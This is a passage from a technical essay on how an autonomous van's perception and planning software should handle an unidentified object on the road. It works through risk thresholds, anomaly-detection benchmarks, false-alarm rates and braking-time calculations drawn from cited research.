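This ordering resembles the van's three responses, but the system uses height where the formula uses probability and harm. Height is much easier to measure, and it works well for telling a shadow from a large crate. But it is a poor guide to harm when the object might be a person lying down, who could fall into the same height class as a tyre.

*Vehicle Deceleration Planning* (2022), a US patent application, covers cases where driving over an object is the least dangerous path. The vehicle compares the object's width with the gap between its tyres, and the object's height with its ground clearance. It also factors in the object's material, so it rates a collapsed cardboard box as less of a threat than a smaller rock. If the vehicle cannot avoid contact within its lane, it brakes gently at first, then harder once the driver behind has had time to react.

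The van could do something similar to stop short of the shape. If it braked at 1 metre per second squared for 1.5 seconds, it would cover about 32 metres and then need to brake at just under 4 to stop in time. That is harder than the steady 2.8 it would need from the start, but the follower would already have reacted to the brake lights.

The application balances rear-end risk against damage to the vehicle, so it too would understate the harm of hitting a person. Both documents describe what their inventors claim, and neither is evidence that vehicles on the road behave this way.

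### Limiting the risk instead

Planners often apply the same reasoning through a weighted sum of risk, delay and discomfort, which lets them trade one for another. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, the planner multiplies a path's length, travel time, roughness and collision risk by separate weights, adds the results, and chooses the path with the lowest total.

A van that uses a weighted sum will take almost any risk if avoiding it is expensive enough. If a needless stop cost $20,000, the van would drive on at a 9% chance of danger. A late-delivery fee also raises the threshold. To prevent the van from taking too much risk, a developer can set a risk limit, which caps the probability or expected harm of a collision for any accepted plan.

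A cap on probability is called a chance constraint. Wang, Jia and colleagues apply one in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) to a car approaching an intersection where pedestrians may be out of sight. The probability of staying safe over a chosen period must exceed 1 − ε, where ε is the risk the designer will tolerate. They explain that ε cannot always be zero because the car might then be unable to move until it had seen everything hidden from it. A van that required certainty would likewise have to stop for every dark shape, since its sensors could rarely prove from 90 metres that one was harmless.

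They estimate the probability by simulating the approach many times, with emergency braking when a pedestrian appears, and counting the runs without a collision. With 1,000 runs, the smallest nonzero risk this method can detect is 1 in 1,000, so testing a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take far more than 100,000 runs. Their mathematical guarantee also assumes that the car starts within the limit, but a tyre falling off a lorry just ahead can put the car over the limit before the planner has made any choice.

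Calculating the collision probability for an object with an uncertain position takes too long while driving, so *Not All Uncertainty Matters* uses a faster approximation. The planner enlarges the object by a margin and treats the larger outline as solid. To set the margin, the detector predicts how far the object's true position may lie from its estimate, both along the road and across it. The planner then makes the margin wide enough to contain the larger of the two errors with a set probability, such as 95% (the 95% quantile of that error).

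Suppose each error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The margin would be 0.67 metres at 95%, 0.84 metres at 99% and 1.37 metres at 99.999%. Reducing the permitted chance of a larger error from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100,000 therefore only doubles the margin. However, the 99.999% figure relies on the normal distribution holding for errors so rare that the developer may never have observed one. If the detector misplaces one dark object in a thousand by three metres, that margin is much too small.

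The approximation also does not address the van's main uncertainty, which is what the shape is. A wider outline accounts only for uncertainty about the shape's position, so a shadow that the detector reports as an object gets the same margin as a person whose position is equally uncertain.

Engineers may also find it hard to keep a chance constraint strict. Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, built a planner for a full-sized off-road vehicle. They decided against chance constraints, partly because their kind of planner would have turned them into soft penalties anyway. A soft penalty adds a term to the planner's objective when the limit is broken, so the planner is again minimizing a weighted sum.

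### Maximum acceptable risk

A planner can use both a risk limit and a weighted sum. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) use the limit to exclude dangerous plans and the weighted sum to choose among the rest.

At each step, the planner generates many possible trajectories. For each trajectory and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm, which ranges from 0 to 1. The harm value is an estimate of the chance of a serious injury, fitted to US crash records, and excludes property damage. It rises with the change in speed during the collision and is higher for people who are not inside a vehicle.

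The planner then compares each trajectory's risk with a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. If at least one trajectory is within the limit and passes the other validity checks, such as whether the vehicle can physically follow it, the planner chooses the passing trajectory with the lowest combined cost of risk, lost mobility and discomfort. If none passes, it minimizes risk alone. The limit therefore caps the risk the planner will accept for the sake of mobility, but the vehicle can still exceed it when no trajectory is within it.

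If the maximum acceptable risk is 1 in 100,000, the van could carry on only if the chance of hitting a person at 50 mph was below about 1 in 100,000, because that collision would have a harm value close to 1. For a collision with a harm value of 0.01, the permitted chance would be 1 in 1,000. The limit for hitting a person happens to match the van's original threshold, but that threshold, C/(C + H), rises with the cost of stopping, while a limit based on maximum acceptable risk does not.

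Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the idea in simulation. In one scenario, a car followed a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtook when it had no risk limit but stayed behind when the limit was 1 in 10 million, even though it had no specific rule about overtaking scooters.

He then ran 2,000 scenarios with different limits and two planners, one of which had no explicit cost for risk in its weighted sum. The other planner weighed total risk, unequal risk, the worst possible harm and each road user's responsibility for the danger.

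| Maximum acceptable risk | Average risk per 100,000, no risk cost | Average risk per 100,000, with risk cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10.8 | 3.83 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.29 | 3.38 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.13 | 2.62 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.25 | 2.46 |
| 1 in a million | 8.63 | 2.48 |

Adding a risk cost reduced average risk by 65%, while the best limit on its own reduced it by 34%. Using both worked better than using either one. This is fairly strong evidence, at least in simulation, against relying only on a limit and leaving risk out of everyday trade-offs.

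A stricter limit did not always make the car safer. When Geisslinger tightened the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 for the planner without a risk cost, risks above 1 in 100,000 fell from 4% of planning steps to 3%, but very high risks became more common and the average risk rose slightly. Total harm fell from 15.21 without a limit to 12.00 at 1 in 100,000, then rose to 12.73 at 1 in a million.

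The worse results at the strictest limit may come partly from the simulation, as Geisslinger suggests. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so slowing down could cause a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. If he is right, the experiment cannot show how strict a limit should be in real traffic.

An earlier journal article on the same method, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), reports that lower limits can reduce risk, which the table supports only up to a point. It also compares automated vehicles with other forms of transport, allowing for psychological effects on acceptance, to estimate what limit society would accept. A developer could instead start from a risk target for the whole fleet, but would still have to divide it among millions of individual decisions.

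The method's collision probabilities account for uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not for uncertainty about detection. The planner therefore could not represent a 1 in 100,000 chance that a stationary dark shape is a person. The harm model also requires the object to be classified as a vehicle or an unprotected person, and the van cannot classify the shape.

The other gap is the planning horizon, or how far ahead the planner predicts. It was two seconds in the scooter scenario, and Geisslinger found that one second was too short to assess the overtaking risk properly. Even two seconds would be too short for the van, which covers about 45 metres in that time. The planner would not predict a collision with the shape until the van had covered half the distance to it, and the van would then have to brake twice as hard to stop in time.

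### Rare disasters and unreliable probabilities

An expected-cost rule treats a 1 in a million chance of a death valued at $10 million as equal to a certain loss of $10. Many people would not accept that the two are equal. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, raise the related concern that a reinforcement learning system that maximizes its average reward can overlook rare catastrophes. They train their system using conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%.

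In the van's case, if the shape has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, all of that danger falls within the worst 1% of outcomes, where it makes up 1 in 1,000. The change therefore raises the expected harm of driving on from $2 to $200, while a needless stop still costs $2. The threshold falls to about 1 in 10 million, as if the developer had multiplied H by 100. Conditional value-at-risk adds caution about extreme harm, but it still needs the same probability estimate.

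A planner could do without probabilities by minimizing the worst possible harm. The van would then stop for every shape that might be a person. Geisslinger notes the criticism that this rule can allow a much more likely harm in order to avoid a slightly worse but very unlikely one, and he uses the rule as only one part of the risk cost.

A limit on probability alone has a different weakness, because it ignores how much harm a collision would do. If ε were 1 in 100,000 for any collision, the van could accept a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing someone but would have to reject a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting an empty box. Multiplying the probability by the harm, as Geisslinger and colleagues do, removes this problem. Separate limits for deaths, injuries and damage would also remove it, and would stop a large number of small savings from offsetting a death.

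Badly calibrated probabilities affect all of these methods. A probability is well calibrated if, among objects to which the software assigns a 1% chance of danger, about 1% turn out to be dangerous. Suppose the software gives the shape a 1 in a million chance of being dangerous, when such shapes are dangerous 1 time in 10,000. The van would carry on under both the expected-cost rule and a limit of 1 in 100,000. The limit may be more misleading, because an engineer could read it as a guarantee.

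Small errors in the estimated probability do less damage under the expected-cost rule than under a fixed limit. The rule switches responses where their expected costs are nearly equal, so a slightly wrong probability leads to a choice that is only slightly worse. A fixed limit can force a switch where the costs are far apart. For example, a limit of 1 in 100,000 could make the van brake hard with a motorcyclist close behind, unless the planner also counts the risk to the motorcyclist.

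One response to poor calibration is to use simpler rules based on quantities the vehicle can measure. Gibson and colleagues tried this in earlier software, capping speed according to the distance and density of possible hazards. The caps were hard to tune, worked poorly in new places and made the vehicle too cautious. Li and colleagues similarly object that fixed safety constraints can cause premature braking at intersections. Their system tightens its constraints when its networks give different predictions or predict widely varying outcomes, but they tested it only in simulation.

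A developer can also calculate how much evidence the van's thresholds would require. If none of n independent, similar cases is dangerous, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of dangerous cases is about 3/n. The developer would therefore need about 133,000 recorded shapes like this one, none of them dangerous, to justify slowing instead of stopping, and about 1.8 million to justify continuing at full speed. With 200,000 examples, all harmless, the van could reasonably slow for the shape, but the data would not support continuing at full speed.

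## Detecting objects the system cannot name

A threshold of 1 in 100,000 does not help with an object that the perception software never reports. A person can easily see a mattress lying across the lane, but a detector trained on cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians has no label for it. The software may discard it as background or mislabel it as one of those five classes.

### How a mattress becomes a car

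A classifier typically computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities always add up to 100%. Suppose a mattress gets raw scores of 1 for car, 0 for truck and −1 for pedestrian. Softmax turns these into 67%, 24% and 9%. A real car with raw scores of 9, 8 and 7 gets the same percentages, because only the differences between the scores matter. The 67% means the mattress looks more like a car than like a truck or a pedestrian, even though it looks very little like any of them.

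Many detectors have a background class for everything the developers did not label. This class is of limited help with unfamiliar objects because its training examples include huge amounts of road and wall but hardly any mattresses. If the detector classifies a mattress on the road as background, the planner never receives the detection.

A wrong label can be less harmful than no label. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) found that networks commonly labelled large unknown objects as pedestrians or other vehicles. In one example, a lidar network labelled a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with high certainty. A planner would probably still stop for a stationary vehicle in its lane, although the prediction module might predict that the chair will drive off.

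### Detecting shape instead of class

Geometric detection finds objects without classifying them. The software estimates the road surface from lidar points or a pair of cameras and reports anything that rises more than a set height above it, so it should not report shadows.

Range is the main difficulty. *Stereo Vision-Based Road Debris Detection System for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* describes a two-camera system that finds debris at least 5 cm high with 90% accuracy, up to 22 metres away. At 25 mph, a vehicle could stop in that distance by braking at about 2.8 metres per second squared. At 50 mph, it would have to brake at about 11 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide.

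Lidar reaches further, but its beams spread out. Beams separated by 0.2 degrees are 8 cm apart at 22 metres and 31 cm apart at 90 metres. A tyre lying flat is about 20 cm high, so at 90 metres it could fit between two beams. The estimate of the road surface is also imperfect. Nekrasov and colleagues note that methods for removing the ground from lidar data are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects.

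An occupancy grid divides the space around the vehicle into cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. When a lidar pulse returns from a cell, the software raises that cell's probability and lowers the probability of the cells the pulse passed through. The grid records a mattress the same way it records a car, so the planner can avoid the mattress without a label.

In the usual update, each return multiplies the odds that a cell is occupied. If one return takes a cell from 50% to 70%, three returns take it to 93%. This assumes that each return is independent evidence, so the cell reaches 93% even if spray from a single lorry causes all three.

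Occupancy networks are neural networks that produce a similar grid, often from camera images alone. They can fill in parts of an object that the sensors do not detect, but they too depend on training data. A network trained on few examples of mattresses lying flat could mark the cells containing one as empty.

Small cells also require more computing resources at long range. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combines camera and lidar data in a bird's-eye grid of 400 by 400 cells, each 25 cm wide, which reaches 50 metres in each direction. Extending the grid to 90 metres would take more than three times as many cells.

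### Scoring how badly a point fits

Anomaly segmentation keeps the classifier and scores each pixel or lidar point by how poorly it fits the known classes. The simplest scores reuse the classifier's output. Subtracting the highest softmax probability from 1 gives the mattress and the car in the example the same score, 0.33. MaxLogit uses the highest raw score instead, which would separate them because the mattress's is 1, far below the car's 9. Another score, entropy, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

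These scores all fail when the classifier is confidently wrong, as it was about the chair. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) introduces LIDO, which also uses the feature vector, a list of numbers the network produces to describe each lidar point. LIDO stores a typical vector for each known class, measures how far a new vector's direction is from the closest typical one, and multiplies this distance by the entropy.

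A separate part of the network learns to give known objects long vectors, so LIDO also treats a short vector as a sign of an anomaly. The final score is the average of this short-vector score and the product of distance and entropy. If a point has a distance of 0.6, an entropy of 0.5 and a short-vector score of 0.5, its anomaly score is (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4, leaving out a rescaling step.

A developer can also train the detector on artificial anomalies. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents NDP, a method that takes real lidar scans, raises random patches of road into smooth bumps and labels the bumps as unknown objects. NDP also learns to adjust its scores for classes that are rare in the training data. With only the bumps as examples of unknown objects, the detector had an average precision of 67%, against 2% with only the dataset's unlabelled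 objects, such as rubbish bins and parking meters. The detector trained on bumps seems to have learned something close to a geometric rule that anything sticking up from the road is suspicious.

A high anomaly score means that an object is unfamiliar, but not necessarily dangerous. A heap of leaves could score higher than a tyre. Before comparing the score with a hazard threshold, a developer has to estimate how often objects with that score are dangerous.

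### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers compare these methods on benchmarks, which are collections of recorded scenes in which people have marked the unknown objects. A common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, where lower is better. To calculate it, researchers lower the cut-off on the anomaly score until 95% of the points on unknown objects are above it, then find the percentage of normal points that are also above it.

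Recall is the share of unknown points that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged points that really are unknown. Average precision combines the two over all cut-offs:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ,

where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the nth cut-off. Suppose a detector has 80% precision while it finds the first half of the points, and 10% for the second half. Its average precision is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%.

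Average precision and the false-positive rate at 95% recall can disagree completely. In the lidar benchmark *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026), the method with the highest average precision (12.57%) had a false-positive rate of 100%. Its top-scoring points were right more often than those of other methods, but it scored some unknown objects so low that catching 95% of the points on unknown objects meant flagging every point. For a vehicle that must avoid nearly every hazard, the false-positive rate at high recall is more useful.

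Both measures count points, so they can hide a missed object. If a nearby chair returns 300 lidar points and a distant tyre returns six, a detector that finds only the chair has a recall of 98%. STU therefore also reports recall for whole objects, counting an object as found only if the predicted and marked regions share more than half of their combined points.

### Results with cameras and lidar

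The best camera results look close to perfect on the obstacle track of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. The track has 382 test images of objects that researchers placed on roads. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the images cover 12 road, lighting and weather conditions in Germany and Switzerland, and only the drivable surface is scored. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 0.06% at 95% recall on this track, with an average precision of 94.1%. On the benchmark's other track, which uses web images of anomalies, its false-positive rate was 7.8%. Researchers still report results on both tracks, as *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does.

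Even 0.06% of the road's pixels can be many more than a distant object covers. If the road fills a quarter of a 1920 × 1080 image, 0.06% of it is about 310 pixels. With a 90-degree lens, a tyre 60 cm wide and 20 cm high would cover only about 13 pixels at 90 metres. A longer lens would enlarge the tyre but narrow the view.

Fishyscapes, an older camera benchmark, has 275 test images of real staged obstacles and 1,000 into which researchers digitally inserted objects. Results on the edited images are weaker evidence, because a detector might respond to traces of the editing.

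STU tests lidar on real objects, including buckets, chairs and surfboards. Most are under a metre high and return fewer than 50 points on average. Its labels cover objects up to 150 metres away, but its scores count only those within 50 metres that return at least five points. The table compares four methods on STU's validation set. The deep ensemble, a simple baseline, uses several trained copies of a network and treats disagreement between them as a sign of an anomaly.

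| Method | Sensors | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Lidar | 37.34% | 6.94% |
| LIDO | Lidar | 34.85% | 27.54% |
| ReinSeg | Lidar and cameras | 10.61% | 35.67% |
| NDP | Lidar | 1.43% | 74.24% |

At its 10.61% rate, ReinSeg wrongly flags 20.55 million normal points over 1,960 scans, or about 10,500 per scan. Only about one in 250 of the points it flags belongs to an unknown object. NDP's rate would give about 1,400 false points per scan. The software can group neighbouring points and discard tiny clusters, but it still has many false points to remove.

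NDP did worse on STU's hidden test set. Its false-positive rate rose to 3.30%, and its recall for whole objects fell from 50.5% to 25.6%. MaxLogit found about the same share of test objects, 26.1%, but the recall and recognition scores together imply that it reported about 89 false objects for each real one it found, compared with about 1.5 for NDP. Recall was low partly because the overlap rule is strict. A van could brake for a chair after detecting only a third of it, but the rule would count that chair as missed.

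None of these scores apply to the shape the van detected at 90 metres. A van that detected it only at 50 metres would have to brake nearly twice as hard.

Bad weather and darkness make the problem harder. Yan and colleagues recorded boxes, ladders, chairs and other objects in clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time conditions. They did not test NDP. Of the methods they tested, LIDO had the lowest false-positive rate at 95% recall, 32.66%, but its average precision was only 4.44%. With one network and the simplest softmax score, a randomly chosen unknown point had only a 26% chance of scoring as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one, compared with the 50% expected from random scoring.

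Yan and colleagues then set each method's cut-off on validation data and applied it unchanged to the test scenes. LIDO relabelled so many ordinary points as unknown that its accuracy on known classes, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 41% to 23%. Tuning a detector to catch unknown objects can therefore make the vehicle worse at recognizing cars and people.

Adding cameras does not always help either. ReinSeg improved on LIDO by using them, but in *DriveOSS*, adding cameras to another network lowered average precision under all five scoring methods. One possible reason for the difference is that ReinSeg lets the images change each lidar feature by at most 10% of its size. Another is that STU contains only clear daytime scenes, in which cameras work well.

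### Moving the confidence cut-off

Benchmarks fix recall at 95% so that researchers can compare methods, but a developer can choose any operating point. In *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, Guo (2025) measured how that choice affects detection distance. He placed a red car in a simulator at five-metre intervals up to 120 metres from a camera, in fog, in rain and on wet roads, by day and night. He tested two detectors, one trained on simulated bad weather and one general-purpose.

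| Detector and test location | Average distance, cut-off 0.25 | Average distance, cut-off 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-weather detector, familiar towns | 65 m | 60 m |
| Bad-weather detector, new towns | 54 m | 51 m |
| General-purpose detector | 42 m | 36 m |

In this test, the training data affected detection distance more than the cut-off did. Raising the cut-off from 0.25 to 0.50 shortened the distance by 3 to 6 metres, which the van covers in about a quarter of a second or less. Moving to new towns shortened it by 9 to 11 metres, and by more than 20 metres for the general-purpose detector.

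The lower cut-off produced more false positives, with the highest rate (3.8%) in the new towns. The general-purpose detector had none at 0.50, but it found the car latest. All these distances are probably optimistic for a dark shape on the road, because a red car is large, bright and in a known class. Even for the car, the distance could fall below 20 metres on a very wet night.

A cut-off also affects the path the planner chooses. Ceccarelli and Montecchi, in *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, ran six detectors on ten recorded driving scenes and compared the path planned from each detector's output with the path planned from the objects' true positions. The cut-off that gave the smallest average difference ranged from 0.05 for one detector to 0.55 for two others, so a developer who replaces a detector cannot safely keep the old cut-off.

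The usual accuracy measure, mean average precision, also did not predict the quality of the path. Two of the detectors had nearly the same score, 0.45 and 0.46, but at their best cut-offs their average path differences were 78.95 and 3.49, where zero is a perfect match.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi also tried a lower cut-off for objects that matter more to the driving. They rated each object by its distance, whether it was on a collision course and how soon it might collide. If the normal cut-off is 0.4 and the adjustment factor is 1.3, a relevant object needs a score of only 0.31 (0.4 / 1.3), while any other object needs 0.52 (0.4 × 1.3). The dark shape that scored 0.35 would now reach the planner, but only if the rating extends far enough to count it as relevant. Several of their best settings gave no weight to a stationary object 90 metres and four seconds away.

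The rule gave a better path than a single cut-off in most comparisons. However, the researchers searched many settings and reported the best ones on the same ten scenes, so some of the improvement may come from fitting those scenes. They also note that their path measure cannot distinguish a dangerous deviation from a harmless one. The detectors were used to find known classes, so the results may not carry over to unidentified objects.

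### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still produce many alarms. At 10 frames a second, the van processes 36,000 frames an hour. If 0.1% of them contain a false alarm, that makes 36 an hour.

Suppose a real hazard appears once in 100 hours and the detector always catches it. Over those 100 hours, the van gets 3,600 false alarms and one correct one, so about one alarm in 3,600 is correct, still well above the threshold of 1 in 100,000. The 3,600 needless stops would cost $7,200 at $2 each, and the one justified stop would avoid $200,000 of harm.

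But the $2 estimate did not account for the drivers behind the van, who would find a stop every 100 seconds intolerable. If a needless stop cost more than about $56, stopping for every alarm would not be worthwhile. The crash risk from a hard stop alone had an estimated cost of $20 to $200, so the van should respond to such weak evidence gently, if at all.

A developer choosing a cut-off should also check the weakest detections it admits. Suppose a lower cut-off raises the share of hazards caught from 95% to 96%, but increases false alarms from 36 to 396 an hour. An alarm is now right about once in 41,000 times on average, which is still above the threshold. But over 100 hours, the lower cut-off adds 36,000 false alarms and catches only an expected 0.01 additional hazards, so the additional alarms are right about once in 3.6 million times. That is below the threshold, so the developer should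 keep the higher cut-off.

For half its alarms to be correct, the detector could give only one false alarm in 100 hours, or one in 3.6 million frames at 10 frames a second. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 10.8 million independent frames without a false alarm to show that a detector was this reliable. The 12,661 frames of *DriveOSS* would last only 21 minutes at the same frame rate. Benchmarks also contain far more hazards per hour than ordinary roads do, so precision measured on them is much higher than a vehicle would achieve in service.

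### Requiring several frames in a row

A tracker's confirmation setting should remove some of these alarms. Suppose it requires detections in three consecutive frames. If errors were independent, the chance of three false detections in a row would be 0.1% × 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a billion, and the van would have a confirmed false alarm about once every 28,000 hours.

In practice, errors persist from frame to frame because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. A shadow that looks like an object in one frame will probably look like one a tenth of a second later. In the table, the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1% of frames, while the chance that a false alarm in one frame is followed by another in the next varies.

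| Chance that the next frame is also false | Confirmed false alarms per hour |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 0.00004 |
| 10% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 4.5 |
| 80% | 4.6 |

If each false frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the 36 false frames an hour form about seven runs, and nearly two-thirds of those last at least three frames. Requiring three detections in a row therefore removes brief flickers, such as those from a stray reflection, but few of the false detections caused by a shadow or a patch of new tarmac.

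If the detector registers a real tyre in 60% of frames, and its misses are independent, it takes nine frames on average, or nearly a second, to get three detections in a row. A rule that accepts three detections in any five frames would usually be faster but would let through more false alarms.

A different type of sensor may confirm a detection better than another frame from the same sensor. For example, a camera can mistake a dark patch for a solid object in a way that lidar does not. If lidar also reported something for one in 100 of the camera's false alarms, requiring both sensors to detect an object would reduce false alarms from 36 an hour to about one every three hours. However, the same rule would suppress a correct camera detection if the lidar beams passed above and below a real tyre at 90 metres.

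The published lidar results do not show how long false detections last. STU and *DriveOSS* both contain recorded sequences, but Nekrasov et al. and Yan et al. scored each scan separately. A developer would have to measure this on long recordings of ordinary driving, counting each run of consecutive frames with false detections as one alarm.

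## Deciding when to act on an uncertain detection

At 10 frames a second, the van travels 2.2 metres while it waits for each extra frame of evidence. Waiting can prevent false braking, but any later stop requires harder braking, and after a certain point the van can no longer stop in time.

### How long the van can wait

If a vehicle is travelling at speed v, and a time t passes between the decision to brake and the start of braking, its stopping distance is

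d = vt + v² / (2a),

where a is the deceleration. Suppose the van's delay is 0.5 seconds. At 50 mph it covers about 11 metres before the brakes act. It then needs another 42 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, or 53 metres in total. At 3 metres per second squared, the total is about 94 metres.

When the shape first appears at 90 metres, it is therefore already too late for the van to stop that gently. The earlier figure of 2.8 metres per second squared assumed no delay. Braking at 6 metres per second squared leaves 37 metres to spare, which the van covers in about 1.7 seconds.

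The table shows how the stop changes the longer the van waits. The last column assumes the same following driver as before, who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

| Time spent waiting | Braking then needed (m/s²) | Gap the following driver needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.2 | 7 m |
| 0.5 s | 3.7 | 9 m |
| 1.0 s | 4.4 | 14 m |
| 1.5 s | 5.5 | 24 m |
| 2.0 s | 7.3 | 35 m |

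The first half-second of waiting adds 2 metres to the gap and the last adds 11, so a developer who assigns the same penalty to every frame of delay will wait too long. If the van cannot brake harder than 6 m/s² and decides after 2 seconds, a third of a second past the deadline, it hits the shape at about 21 mph. If it decides after 2.5 seconds, it hits at more than 33 mph.

Human drivers have less time to spare. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes an emergency braking model with a 0.75-second delay, which would cut the van's 1.7 seconds to 1.4. The survey also cites a driving test in which the threshold for participants to start braking was 2.5 seconds before a collision, just before the van's last chance for a hard stop, which comes 2.4 seconds before it would reach the shape.

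The 1.7 seconds may be barely enough to get useful evidence. Lidar beams separated by 0.2 degrees are 20 cm apart at 57 metres, so a beam is sure to hit a tyre 20 cm high only within that distance. The van reaches that point after about 1.5 seconds. A tracker that needs three measurements would confirm the tyre 0.2 seconds later, at the last moment when the van could still make a hard stop. A beam might hit the tyre earlier by chance, but a developer should not rely on that.

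### Whether another look is worth the distance

Suppose the van can either stop now or look for one more second and stop only if the shape still seems dangerous. Let m be the chance that the second look wrongly clears a dangerous object. With p, C and H as before, waiting avoids a needless stop in a share 1 − p of cases and loses H in a share pm. It is the cheaper choice when

m < (1 − p)C / (pH).

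With C at $2 and H at $200,000, a shape with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous is worth a second look before braking if that look misses fewer than 10% of dangerous objects. The limit falls to 1% for a 1 in 1,000 chance and 0.1% for a 1 in 100 chance. The vehicle should therefore wait if the shape is probably harmless and brake immediately if it already looks dangerous. The formula ignores false positives in the second look and the extra cost of a harder stop, both of which make waiting less attractive.

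Statisticians have a general theory of when to stop collecting evidence. In Abraham Wald's sequential test, each observation raises or lowers a running total, and the test ends when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) describes the aim as making reliable decisions in the shortest average time.

The van's thresholds are so low that the lower one is hard to reach. Suppose the shape starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and each frame that resembles a shadow halves the odds. The van needs ten such frames, or about a second, to bring the chance below 1.7 in a million, where it could continue at full speed. If each frame reduces the odds by only a fifth, because the frames are not independent, the van needs 29, and by then it is too late for a hard stop.

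The standard test also has no deadline. A van has to either brake or continue when it reaches the last point at which it can still stop, so the two limits have to meet by then. The same evidence about a shape may therefore justify another look at 90 metres but a stop at 55 metres.

*Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making* also proposes a check of whether a system uses its evidence well. Once the decision is known, the time it took should give no further information about which answer was true. For instance, if slow "harmless" verdicts were wrong more often than fast ones, the system would be wasting information. But adding the same delay to every decision does not change the check's result, so a system can pass and still be needlessly slow.

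Some uncertainty is not worth resolving because the answer would not change the vehicle's plan. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* covers a vehicle that can query a slower, more capable model in the cloud. Before relying on the answer, the system simulates several versions of the scene that fit the sensor data, plans a path through each, and estimates how much knowing the true version would improve the plan. For the van, learning whether the shape is a shadow or a tyre would change the plan if the answer arrived within the 1.7 seconds, but identifying a shape beside the road probably would not.

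In a driving simulator, this rule halved unnecessary requests compared with asking at fixed intervals, and it raised the share of successful trips by more than 6%. The estimate comes from a limited number of simulations, so it could miss rare dangers. If the system drew 50 versions of the scene at random, a possibility with a 1 in 1,000 chance would be missing from all of them 95% of the time. A developer would have to deliberately include rare possibilities, such as a person lying in the road.

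More computing does not reliably improve the decision. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* compared a braking controller's decisions on 850 recorded scenes using a detector's low-resolution mode and its high-resolution mode, which needs more computing. The high-resolution mode affected the quality of the decision in about 8% of frames, and in 47% of those it made the decision worse. In one frame, it detected a bus that the low-resolution mode had missed but wrongly placed it in the car's path, which made the controller brake hard.

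Using the better mode on every frame reduced the total braking error by an estimated 1%, with a range from an 18% increase to a 17% reduction. Using it only on the fifth of frames where it helped most, chosen with hindsight, would have reduced the error by 31%. These figures exclude the time the extra computing takes, so the benefit would be smaller on a moving van.

### Braking gently while looking

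The van can also start braking before it identifies the shape. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared while it collects more evidence, it can wait 2.9 seconds instead of 1.7 before it must brake at 6 metres per second squared to stop in time. By then it will have slowed to about 37 mph. The driver behind needs a gap of only 3 metres for the gentle phase, and if the shape turns out to be a shadow, the van releases the brakes and loses a second or two.

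This is much better than holding full speed and hoping that the next frames resolve the uncertainty. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026), a mathematical study of decision makers that gather noisy observations while moving, similarly recommends hedging when information is uncertain and the stakes are high. It also finds that approaching an uncertain option can be worthwhile purely for a better view, which applies to the van as long as it can still stop.

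*When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) encourages a planner to investigate uncertain objects by adding a penalty for uncertainty to its costs, equal to 1 minus a measure of clarity between 0 and 1. The penalty makes the planner favour actions that will improve later observations. It vanishes as the uncertainty does, so the planner needs no separate rule for when to stop investigating. The weight on the penalty still matters, since too high a weight might make a van drift across its lane to get a better view of a shadow. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) warns that moving for a better view takes time and can conflict with collision avoidance.

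Steering is a riskier way to hedge than braking because its safety depends on what the sensors cannot detect. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a driver decides to change lanes based only on the visible traffic, ignoring how it relates to what is hidden. The expected loss is 0.02, compared with zero for staying in lane. The numbers are artificial, but the example and the debris statistics both support braking over swerving when the view is incomplete.

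### Delays after the detection

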